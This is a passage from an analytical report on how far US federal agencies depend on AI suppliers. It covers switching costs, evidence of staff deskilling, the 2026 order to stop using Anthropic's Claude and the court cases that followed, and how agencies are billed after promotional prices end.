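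An office that uses AI mostly to summarize and draft could switch to a different chat tool and be working normally within days. Many agencies have several such tools. *Agentic AI in Government Innovation* (Green and Hahm, 2026) describes active arrangements or pilots between the federal government and a range of model providers and software vendors as of February 2026. GSA's pre-negotiated agreements also spare an agency a separate procurement each time it wants a rival product.

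Having several services does less to protect an agency from a general price rise. The Claude and ChatGPT offers were both due to end on 30 September 2026. Will (2026) reported in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* that agencies also had to start paying that month for USAi, the government's own AI platform, which had been free. An agency with all three could still choose the cheapest, but it no longer had an almost free option.

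The reply is also weaker for AI agents than for chat, because an agency may have licenses for three services but have built all its agents on one of them. Some agencies may have discovered this when they had to stop using Claude in 2026. Tillipman's distinction between behavioral and technical lock-in is less clear here than it seems, because her own example is an account full of projects, which a user would lose by changing supplier. She had earlier told ProPublica, in a story about free technology in general, that users come to rely on one provider.

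Her claim that agencies will lose their bargaining power when contracts are renewed therefore seems too strong for an agency that only uses chat, but about right for one that has built its work around a single supplier's agents. Her argument is based on procurement law, switching-cost theory and published prices, and includes no measurements of how dependent agencies have become.

If an agency simply ends a service, its staff may also keep using AI. In a July 2026 Thomson Reuters study cited by FedScoop, 27% of government professionals reported using AI tools their organization had not approved. The figure does not measure use after a service is withdrawn, and people may underreport something their employer forbids. But it suggests that ending a contract would move some use to personal accounts, where the agency cannot secure the data or keep records.

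### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken trained professionals' skills comes from four endoscopy centers in Poland. In late 2021 they introduced software that highlights possible polyps during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

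Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas per examination did not change.

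The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so another change that winter could explain part of the drop. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation and concludes that the available studies do not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters. For the six experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI and 27.2% after its removal, a difference that chance could easily explain. For the seven inexperienced doctors, it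 rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. After AI was removed, their rate was 36.3%, which did not differ significantly from the starting level once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that when researchers measured the doctors' unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Skill might decline while people have the tool and recover once it is gone. For an agency, the Polish result is closer to what would happen in a temporary outage, and the Norwegian one to what would happen when a contract ends. The Norwegian evidence is not conclusive, because the experienced doctors had gained nothing measurable from the software and so may never have relied on it, and some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase.

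Neither study's findings apply directly to a benefits office. Spotting a polyp is a visual task that takes seconds and has a checkable result, while a caseworker reads files, weighs evidence and writes decisions, often with no agreed measure of quality. The comparison does suggest that even experienced staff can get worse at unaided work. An organization could detect such a decline by recording unaided performance before and after introducing AI, which was the only way the Polish centers could detect theirs.

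Studies of written and numerical work mostly involve learners. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) summarizes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students. Students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor got 48% better practice grades than the control group, but did 17% worse on an exam without it. In another experiment, 52 developers learned a new programming library. Those who had used AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others.

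*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments with adults recruited online. In the first, participants solved fraction problems for about 15 minutes, some with an AI assistant that was removed without warning before the last three problems. Those who had used the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% in the control group, but the way the researchers excluded weak participants may have exaggerated the gap. In a second experiment that corrected this, the two groups solved 71% and 77%. Participants who mostly asked for answers scored 65%, while those who asked for hints scored 76%, but participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the gap. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so the results may reflect willingness to make an effort more than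 ability, and an employee with a caseload has more reason to try.

Other results point the opposite way. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mainly asked it to explain concepts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cautions that the studies showing losses do not by themselves establish lasting skill loss. For an agency, the more certain risk is probably that new staff never learn to do the work unaided, since most of the evidence concerns people who were still learning.

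In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten frequent AI users in South Korea, most of them students, to stop using AI for four working days. Participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards and misjudged how long things would take. One said they would rather switch from ChatGPT to Grok than ask another person, so they depended on AI but had hardly any loyalty to a supplier. But some who did ask colleagues found them more helpful.

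By contrast, *Beyond Code* (2025) describes a study that found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of Italian programmers' output on the code-sharing site GitHub after Italy blocked ChatGPT in 2023. Less experienced programmers did better. ChatGPT was only about four months old when it was blocked, so few people could have built their work around it. The study is good evidence that a brief trial creates little dependence, but it covered a short period and cannot show the effect of two years of daily use.

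### Staff cuts and hiring

Staff who lose a skill may regain it with practice. If the agency has let those staff go, it has to recruit and train replacements, which takes much longer.

The federal government has openly connected AI with its smaller workforce. Nextgov/FCW, the news site that published Robles (2026), *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*, also reported that the federal chief information officer said the administration hoped AI could mitigate staffing losses. As described earlier, a civil rights office at HHS disclosed AI pilots meant to address a staff shortage. In both cases, the evidence shows that officials turned to AI after losing people, but not how many posts, if any, they cut because they expected AI to do the work. The resulting dependence could be much the same, since either way the office relies on the tool to keep up.

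Over a longer period, hiring may matter as much as dismissals. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites payroll data from the Stanford AI Index showing that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 has fallen by nearly 20% since late 2022, while employment of older developers at the same firms grew by 6% to 12%. The paper warns that a firm that stops hiring junior developers will eventually run short of senior ones. The data are not specific to government agencies, and AI may not be the main cause. But an agency that left its entry-level caseworker jobs unfilled would face the same problem, and would notice it only when its experienced staff retired.

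Many governments also have no software of their own to switch to. Five of the seven cities in Johnson and colleagues' study had no capacity to develop AI internally.

### What it would cost an agency of 10,000 to switch

No public agency seems to have published its cost of moving from one AI supplier to another, so any figure must rely on assumptions. The estimate below assumes that 4,000 of the agency's 10,000 employees actively use the service, close to the 43% share at the Defense Department, and that 1,000 of those 4,000 use it heavily. An hour of ordinary staff time costs $75, including benefits and overhead, and an hour of specialist time costs $150. During the move, the agency also pays $60 per active user per month for a second service. The hours and the numbers of agents are guesses, so the estimate has three cases.

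| Cost | Chat only | Some agents | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining 4,000 users | 1 hour each: $300,000 | 3 hours each: $900,000 | 8 hours each: $2,400,000 |
| Moving 1,000 heavy users' projects and prompts | 2 hours each: $150,000 | 8 hours each: $600,000 | 20 hours each: $1,500,000 |
| Rebuilding agents (specialist time) | None | 50 agents, 100 hours each: $750,000 | 200 agents, 300 hours each: $9,000,000 |
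| Security approval and ordering (specialist time) | 500 hours: $75,000 | 2,000 hours: $300,000 | 6,000 hours: $900,000 |
| Exporting and checking records (specialist time) | 500 hours: $75,000 | 1,000 hours: $150,000 | 3,000 hours: $450,000 |
| Paying for two services | 1 month: $240,000 | 2 months: $480,000 | 6 months: $1,440,000 |
| Total | $840,000 | $3,180,000 | $15,690,000 |
| Per employee | $84 | $318 | $1,569 |
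| Per active user | $210 | $795 | about $3,920 |

The agents account for most of the difference between the cases. Rebuilding them makes up 57% of the total in the last column, so an agency that wants to be able to switch services later would do better to track how many agents it builds than how many people have a login.

These are one-time costs, so the markup an agency would accept before switching depends on how far ahead it plans. Suppose a rival offers the list price of $720 per seat per year and the agency renews only its 4,000 active seats. In the middle case, where switching costs $795 per seat, an agency that plans three years ahead would accept a markup of up to $265 per seat per year. If it considered only this year's budget, it would accept up to the full $795 and pay more than double the rival's price. With chat alone, the three-year figure is $70. A rival that offered to help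 with the move would reduce all of these amounts.

Giving up AI altogether would cost far more than changing supplier. If the service saves each active user one hour a week over a 46-week year, the agency gains 184,000 hours a year, worth $13.8 million. Without AI, it would lose that amount every year, which is over four times the one-time cost of switching in the middle case. One hour a week is cautious compared with the 95 minutes a day from the Pennsylvania pilot that OpenAI promotes, but it could still be too high if staff spend the time they save checking the output.

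Those 184,000 hours equal about 88 full-time posts. If the agency kept the 88 people, losing the AI service would slow its work and perhaps create a backlog. If it cut the posts, losing the service would force it to refill them, and until it did, it might pay up to $13.8 million a year to keep the service. That is $3,450 per active user, nearly five times the list price, and only competition between suppliers would keep the actual price below that maximum.

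## What happened when agencies had to stop using Claude in 2026

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because of a dispute over military use, not price. The order made many agencies replace an AI supplier at the same time and with almost no warning. Their experience is the best available evidence of how hard that is.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

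Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for most national security work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He later gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept that language. The company refused on 26 February, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

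The Pentagon said it must be free to use the software it buys for any lawful purpose, and its spokesman denied that it wanted mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said he could not risk Claude stopping work mid-mission. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that AI could not handle some uses safely and reliably, and that others could undermine democratic values. He said the limits on mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons were the only ones he insisted on. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported both positions.

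Trump issued his order on social media on 27 February. Shortly after the deadline passed that day, Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds.

### Civilian agencies in the first weeks

Each agency chose its own pace for phasing out Claude because it was unclear how long agencies had. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most had to stop at once and that the Pentagon had longer. *US State Department switches to OpenAI*, a Reuters report carried by Geo News, described a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and for other agencies already using the products. Nearly three weeks after the order, several agencies still had no formal guidance beyond the president's post, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic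 throws agencies into limbo* (2026).

GSA removed Anthropic from the Multiple Award Schedule and from USAi, the government's AI platform, the same day, according to its announcement. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* reports that GSA also ended the dollar-a-year deal for Claude. Agencies could no longer place new orders through the usual route, but those that already had Claude on their own systems had to remove it themselves.

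Three reports describe most of what the agencies did: FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* and Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026).

| Agency | Use of Claude | First response | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | Chat and coding, thousands of staff | Disabled by 2 March | ChatGPT and Gemini, already available |
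| Food and Drug Administration (FDA), part of HHS | A model inside Elsa, its internal AI tool | Kept at first, with a change announced | Gemini, already in Elsa |
| State | The model behind StateChat, its internal chatbot | Replaced within about a week | OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Treasury | Coding, about 100 engineers | Replaced within about a week | OpenAI's Codex and Gemini, with Grok in testing |
| Office of Personnel Management | Drafting and summaries, in a trial | Stopped within days | None named |
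| NASA | One pilot chatbot and one planned | Promised to finish within six months | None named |
| Energy | Research at national laboratories | Still reviewing in mid-March | None named |

The agencies that moved fastest already had another model available. The State Department had designed StateChat to run on several models, and a person with direct knowledge of the system told FedScoop that the order had proved this approach right. A Treasury spokesman said the engineers' migration had "proceeded easily". The Treasury secretary had publicly championed the ban, so his department had a reason to say so, but the claim is plausible because programmers keep their code in their own files, which any coding assistant can read.

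Moving quickly could mean accepting an older model. When StateChat, the chatbot diplomats used, switched from Claude to GPT-4.1, its training data cutoff went back 13 months, from June 2025 to May 2024. Staff who had set up custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after the order, to move them.

HHS staff had even less time. The department's AI leaders received notice less than an hour after Trump's post, and an agency leader told The Hill that employees had only a few hours to save their chats and coding projects. The same person said that "everybody's work was lost", but when HHS restored Claude in the spring, it told staff that their earlier conversations and data were back too, according to TechRadar's *'Orwellian Notion': Federal workers can access Claude AI again* (2026). Their only certain losses were about a month's access and the time spent on any work they had redone.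 An agency that leaves a supplier for good can't count on getting its files back.

The most quoted complaint came from an FDA employee, who told NOTUS that the change would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee spoke anonymously before the change had happened, and added the condition "if confirmed". They considered Claude by far the best of the FDA's tools for scientific reviews and doubted that Gemini could replace it. Those efforts included a year of teaching reviewers to write prompts. Some of that teaching would carry over to another model, though prompts tuned to Claude would need retesting. At the time, Elsa, the FDA's AI tool, still offered both models, and a notice on an internal FDA website said Gemini would become the main one.

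Several agencies first had to find out where they were using Claude. HHS told its divisions' chief information officers to identify dependencies and possible alternatives, but not to change anything yet. FedScoop checked the 2025 AI inventories of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and said this was almost certainly an undercount. Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although 100 of its engineers used it. The Department of Veterans Affairs used Claude through another company's cybersecurity product, which accessed the model through Amazon's cloud. An agency can therefore depend on a model that appears in none of its contracts.

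### Seven months at the Pentagon

The Pentagon had more to replace, because Claude was the only frontier model on its classified networks. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, or by 2 September.

In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a source close to Palantir, the data company that hosted Claude on those networks, called replacing the model itself "simple." Replacing what people had built around it was harder. Palantir's Maven, a platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting, contained prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Developers expected to lose agents they had built to search large volumes of data. In some offices, staff went back to querying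 datasets by hand in Excel. The details about Maven, the agents and Excel come from Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report based largely on anonymous officials and contractors.

Forecasts of how long it would take to replace Claude varied. Defense One's sources said regaining a comparable tool would take three months or longer, possibly more than twelve. Joe Saunders, who runs a defense contractor, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

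On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The process took about seven months. It ran past the deadline because Claude was part of so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of the BBC's reporting.

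Seven months is an imperfect measure of how hard it was to stop using Claude. The department's leaders wanted Claude gone, and within hours of the blacklisting OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on classified networks, so the Pentagon had advantages that an ordinary agency would lack. But some staff deliberately went slowly. They were still using Claude to build workflows, or expected the two sides to settle. A chief information officer at one federal agency admitted to betting on a settlement before the six months ran out.

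Nobody has published a comparison of agencies' work before and after they stopped using Claude. In March a contractor told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that xAI's Grok often answered the same question inconsistently. In September Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster. Michael had led the fight against Anthropic, the contractor disliked the order, and both were describing models that change every few months. Michael also conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of who was right in the dispute.

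Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worried that staff would be slightly more likely to trust the AI too much soon after a switch. Every model makes its own kinds of mistakes, and users learn over months which answers to check. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's errors and miss the new model's. According to Scientific American, the heaviest users would be the most exposed because they had built the most customized workflows.

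### How Claude came back

Anthropic sued in March, and by early April, five weeks after the president's order, civilian agencies could use and buy Claude again. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal district judge in Northern California, suspended the order and Hegseth's designation while the case went on. Her injunction covered 17 named agencies, according to Kilpatrick's *Anthropic Granted Preliminary Injunction by Federal Court Regarding “Supply Chain Risk” Designation*, and took effect on 2 April. The next day GSA (2026) announced that it was restoring Anthropic to the purchasing schedule and to its own services. GSA's list of discounts from 7 May included the $1 price for Claude.

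Because the ban was so short, some systems may never have moved. NASA had planned on six months for the move, and the injunction came in the second month. There is no sign that the Energy Department's review led it to remove Claude. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) reported that the department's top IT official said in September that "everybody wants" Claude, and that the Federal Communications Commission had ordered it in May and again in July. Even within the Defense Department, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model, after the designation.

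On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and that the designation was "arbitrary and capricious", according to Xinhua's *U.S. judge rules Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic unlawful* (2026). The Pentagon could still choose another supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026), but it could not punish Anthropic outside that contract.

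The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and only the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit can review such a decision. On 25 September that court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority said it did not dispute Lin's reading of the narrower law in her case, but held that the 2018 act covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the act required deception or subversion and did not cover a supplier that openly enforced its own terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. Further appeals are possible. For now, the exclusion remains in force at the Defense Department, and civilian agencies can still buy Claude.

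Anthropic had said it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. The court's majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old ones. A customer that needs updates therefore depends on what its supplier decides later, even if the current version works perfectly. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining every use of Claude by every contractor. A better record of those uses would have made a narrower ban more practical.

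### Switching when price doesn't matter

Chat users moved in days, while the Pentagon's custom workflows took months. This fits the estimates for an agency of 10,000, in which rebuilding agents made up most of the cost of a difficult switch. For the hardest case, the estimates included six months of running two services. The Pentagon needed about seven, although it is far larger than the imagined agency and has much stricter security rules.

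No agency seems to have published the total cost of replacing Claude. Government contracts lawyers told The Hill that agencies would face extra costs, partly because contractors who had to replace it could ask for compensation.

The episode also doesn't show how large a price increase an agency would accept before leaving. The civilian agencies left because the president told them to, and the main alternatives, ChatGPT and Gemini, were nearly free as well. If the replacement had cost $60 per seat per month, the list price of Claude for Government, an agency with 10,000 seats would have needed $600,000 a month, starting in the middle of a budget year. It might have gone without a replacement for some time.

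The switch was probably also easier because it came early. The dollar offer for Claude was little more than six months old when the order came, and the Office of Personnel Management said it was still in the initial steps of adopting the tool. Agencies that had used a model for two or three years would probably have had more agents to rebuild and more staff trained on it.

The order also removed only one supplier. HHS employees who lost Claude on a Monday could open ChatGPT or Gemini the same day, so the department never had to find out whether it could keep up with its work without AI.

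## What agencies were charged when the offers ended

The ban on Claude removed a supplier but did not change prices. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic remained suppliers but replaced their dollar offers with consumption-based pricing at a large discount, while Google kept charging 47 cents. For most agencies, the new bill depended more on how staff used the tools than on the size of the discount.

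### The new terms

OpenAI was the first to settle, with a new agreement that began on 1 October 2026 and runs for 27 months. GSA says it takes 50% off token use for all ChatGPT models and requires no minimum order or spending commitment. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI is also waiving a license fee of $15 per user per month. For an agency with 10,000 users, that waiver is worth $1.8 million a year. The offer includes GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, and half-price access to parts of Daybreak, its cybersecurity platform. OpenAI says the deal extends access to about 23 million people across every level of government.

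Anthropic first extended its $1 price until 31 October, as Will reported in mid-September in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* (2026). On 27 October, GSA announced the replacement, a 40% discount on tokens for all Claude models, with no minimum purchase, that lasts until January 2029. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) described the new deal as following OpenAI's lead.

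GSA's price table lists the Anthropic product as Claude Enterprise, which normally costs $20 per seat per month plus token charges. The table doesn't list a waiver of the seat fee, so an agency should ask about it before ordering. If the fee applies, 10,000 seats would cost $2.4 million a year before token charges.

Google has extended its offer twice, first to 15 November and then to 28 February 2027. The price is still 47 cents per agency, with 20% off Google's own cloud services. The first extension ran out on a Sunday, and the second appeared on GSA's website the following Tuesday, according to *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026). Google declined to comment.

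xAI and Perplexity have not yet had to renew, because their offers run for 18 months. Microsoft's position is harder to establish. GSA's list from May offers Copilot free for the first year, along with a "multi-year blended discount" on Copilot and the G5 license. The details are in a discount sheet that only government users can open, so outsiders can't tell what the second year costs.

| Supplier | Terms in late November 2026 | Until | When the new terms became public |
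|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% off tokens, license fee waived | 31 December 2028 | 20 days before the old offer ended |
| Anthropic | 40% off tokens | January 2029 | 4 days before |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | 28 February 2027 | 2 days after |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | March 2027 | No new terms yet |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | March 2027 | No new terms yet |
| Microsoft | Copilot free in year one, then a discount | Varies by agency | Rate not public |

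Agencies may have heard more in private, since a GSA official had previewed new deals and extensions some weeks before the September deadline. But four days is very little time to get quotes, find money and place an order. OpenAI's timing was easier for agencies, because 1 October is also the first day of the federal budget year. The Gemini, Grok and Perplexity prices expire in February and March 2027, about halfway through that year. Until then, an agency that can't afford tokens can still get any of these three services for less than a dollar each, if they meet its security requirements.

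Both token discounts are smaller than the 70% to 90% that GSA advertises for ordinary software under OneGov. They also apply to a list price that the supplier sets, so an agency's price per token can still change.

### What resellers had said about renewal

An agency trying to budget in advance would have had little information, and some of it was wrong. In August 2026 FedScoop looked at what Carahsoft, the reseller for all three expiring offers, was telling customers. Google's customers would have to renew "at a per user price". OpenAI's customers would pay a tiered price based on the number of users, and their subscriptions would not renew automatically. For Claude, Carahsoft gave only the date when access would end.

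These descriptions suggested that OpenAI would charge by headcount, but it then charged by the token. Token pricing helps an agency with thousands of occasional users and hurts one with a few hundred people running agents all day. To save money at renewal, an agency would have needed to reduce its token use rather than its number of users.

The lack of automatic renewal keeps an agency from incurring a large bill that nobody approved, but it also means the service stops if the new order is late. Carahsoft's original purchase guide for Claude stated that both the offer and access would expire on the end date.

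In December 2025 Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, told FedScoop that he did not think the price would stay at $1. He expected suppliers to at least tell agencies how much they had used, what the computing and overhead cost, and how much the supplier wanted to earn. The public terms include none of this. Agencies may have received usage figures privately, but a percentage off list price does not show what it costs to serve the buyer.

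### The HHS notice

The clearest sign of dependence so far came from HHS. FedScoop's *HHS rolls out Claude departmentwide* reported that the department made Claude available to all its staff in December 2025, a couple of months after ChatGPT. On 19 October 2026, 12 days before the dollar price ended, HHS published a notice that it intended to award Anthropic a sole-source contract, one made without competition.

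FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026) quotes the notice, in which HHS called the contract a "limited continuity of services award" that would last until it could hold a competition. HHS said it needed chat, drafting, summarization, data-analysis workflows, access for applications and administrative controls. It argued that only Claude would do, because Claude is Anthropic's proprietary product and the department needed "continuity of the existing Claude deployment". The notice did not make clear which agreements the award would continue, but Bruce (2026), in *HHS plans no-bid enterprise AI deal with Anthropic*, tied the award to the expiry of the dollar offer and to keeping Claude running for the department's workforce.

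The argument depends on how HHS defines its need. If the department needs chat, drafting and summaries, several companies sell them, and its staff already had ChatGPT. If it needs to continue its existing Claude deployment, only Claude qualifies. But by that reasoning, a department could avoid competition for any product it already uses.

Jessica Tillipman, the procurement scholar who had warned about these offers in March, told FedScoop that the notice looked like an admission of dependence. She questioned the claim that only one company could supply the services, which seemed to her to be fairly general chatbots. If switching had become too troublesome or expensive, she said, HHS had negotiated poorly despite all the warnings. She thought the department was avoiding a nuisance, which she said was "not a normal justification".

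HHS's experience supports her. When it disabled Claude during the ban in March, staff still had ChatGPT and Gemini, so the department would have found out then if Claude had been irreplaceable for general office work.

Still, a short contract could be worth its price if it spares HHS staff another scramble to save their chats and projects while the department compares suppliers properly. When HHS published the notice, GSA had not yet announced a successor to the dollar offer, so the department faced a real risk of losing the service on 31 October.

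The department can't easily explain why it was in that position. It adopted Claude knowing that the price was temporary. It had already received two extensions totaling nearly twelve weeks. It had ten months from the rollout to run a competition, or at least start one.

HHS says it will eventually buy through a blanket purchase agreement with several suppliers, a standing arrangement that lets a department order from any company that qualifies. That would suit HHS better than a single contract because it already uses more than one model. In October it was unclear whether the competition for the agreement had begun.

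The department's bargaining position may have improved eight days after the notice, when GSA announced the 40% discount. A supplier that had just offered that rate to every city and county in the country would struggle to charge HHS more per token. The sole-source award may therefore not raise the price much, even though HHS gave up the chance to collect rival quotes. There seems to be no public record yet of what HHS agreed to pay, or for how long. HHS and Anthropic did not answer FedScoop's questions.

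### GSA's $1.4 billion

GSA says OneGov's AI agreements have saved $1.4 billion, most of the $1.68 billion it claims for the whole program. The AI savings work out to $400 for each employee with access. GSA did not explain how it calculated the savings.

To calculate a saving, GSA needs a price that agencies would otherwise have paid. It could use what they paid before, but few agencies had bought these services for their whole workforce before 2025, so there was little earlier spending to reduce. It could instead use the list price, which makes the numbers at least plausible. A seat at $60 a month costs $720 a year, so $400 would cover a little under seven months of that seat, or a full year of one that cost about $33 a month.

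GSA describes other OneGov deals the same way. It lists Adobe's as 70% off "standard pricing" and ServiceNow's as up to 70% off list price. But it says its staff also use past spending and market research to assess prices, so it may have used a benchmark below list price. GSA most likely counted savings against list price or something close to it, but it has not confirmed this.

A saving of this kind measures the revenue suppliers gave up at list price, assuming they could have sold all those seats. It is a poor guide to how much the agencies benefited. Suppose an agency of 10,000 people took Claude for Government for a dollar. It saved $7.2 million against list price. If it had been required to pay, it might have bought seats only for its 4,000 active users, at $2.88 million, or only for its 1,000 heaviest users, at $720,000. If it previously had no AI budget, its spending did not fall.

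The $400 average also includes people who have never opened the tool. A figure for the promotional period also excludes what agencies pay afterward, when any cost of dependence would appear. No one can judge whether the program saved money over its life unless GSA publishes what agencies spent on the same services in the first two or three years after the promotional prices ended, and how much they used them.

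### Falling prices and rising bills

AI can get cheaper while AI bills rise, because the two trends involve different prices. The price of a token is what the supplier lists for it. The price of a capability is the cost of doing a particular job to a particular standard. The bill is the price of each job multiplied by the number of jobs.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per job. Suppose one model costs $15 per million tokens and uses 2,000 tokens to answer a question. Another costs $3 per million but works through the problem at greater length and uses 12,000. The first answer costs 3 cents and the second 3.6 cents, although the second model's tokens are 80% cheaper.

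The research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In one of its examples, the cost fell much faster than that average. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

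When prices fall 13-fold a year, they halve in a little over three months. OpenAI's 50% discount therefore saves about as much as waiting three months and then moving to a cheaper model that can do the same job. Anthropic's 40% discount is equivalent to waiting about two and a half months. An agency that chooses its models carefully can save far more than it does from the discounts GSA negotiated.

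Few agencies will get the full 13-fold price drop, however. A model that matches an older one on a science benchmark may still write worse letters, and staff have to spend time retesting prompts and agents when they switch. Many users also want the newest model. An agency that always buys the most capable model gets better results every year but pays roughly the same price per token, so its bill does not fall.

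Meanwhile, use is growing quickly. Spending by Anthropic's existing customers rose about ninefold in a year, but token prices did not, so most of the increase must have come from customers using more tokens or choosing more expensive models. Gartner, an analyst firm, predicted in June that AI coding tools would cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028. Comparable figures for government agencies don't seem to exist.

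Agents are the main reason token use can grow faster than prices fall. A chat answer takes one pass through the model. An agent checking a claimant's file might take 30 or 40 steps, and the model rereads much of the earlier text at each one. If an agent's task uses 100 times as many tokens as a short chat, and prices fall 13-fold a year, it would take about 21 months for the task to cost what the chat costs now.

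### A bill for 10,000 staff

An agency can estimate its own bill with one multiplication:

annual bill = users × tasks per user × tokens per task × price per token × (1 − discount)

The example below uses the same agency of 10,000 employees, of whom 4,000 are active users and 1,000 are heavy users. Each user does 10 tasks a day for 230 working days. Suppliers charge less for text the model reads than for text it writes, so the average price per token depends on the mix. The assumed rates are $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, which Anthropic charged for its mid-range Sonnet models through 2025. An agency should substitute the current rates for the model it uses, and the bill will change in proportion.

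| Type of use | Users | Tokens per task | Average price per million | Bill at list price | With 40% off | With 50% off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chats | 4,000 | 6,000 | $5.00 | $276,000 | $166,000 | $138,000 |
| Chats about long files | 4,000 | 60,000 | $3.20 | $1.77 million | $1.06 million | $883,000 |
| Agents, heavy users only | 1,000 | 600,000 | $3.50 | $4.83 million | $2.90 million | $2.42 million |
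| Agents, all active users | 4,000 | 600,000 | $3.50 | $19.32 million | $11.59 million | $9.66 million |

The token counts are guesses, and the agent rows are probably too high for a well-built system. Suppliers usually charge much less for text the model has just processed. If nine-tenths of the agents' input were repeated text billed at a tenth of the normal rate, the agent bills would be about a third of the amounts shown, which is still several times the bill for short chats.

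The end of the dollar offer causes little trouble for an agency that uses AI only for chat. A bill of $138,000 or $166,000 is about $14 to $17 per employee per year, far less than the $2.88 million that 4,000 seats of Claude for Government would cost at list price. At this level of use, seat fees matter more than token prices. OpenAI's waiver of seat fees saves the agency $720,000 a year on 4,000 users, five times what it saves from the token discount. A rival's lower token price would not tempt the agency to switch, since switching would cost an estimated $840,000, or about five years of its Claude bills.

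With agents, however, each task in the example costs $1.26 at 40% off, so a user who runs more than two or three a day costs more per month than a $60 seat. The seat has usage limits, so it may not cover that much work.

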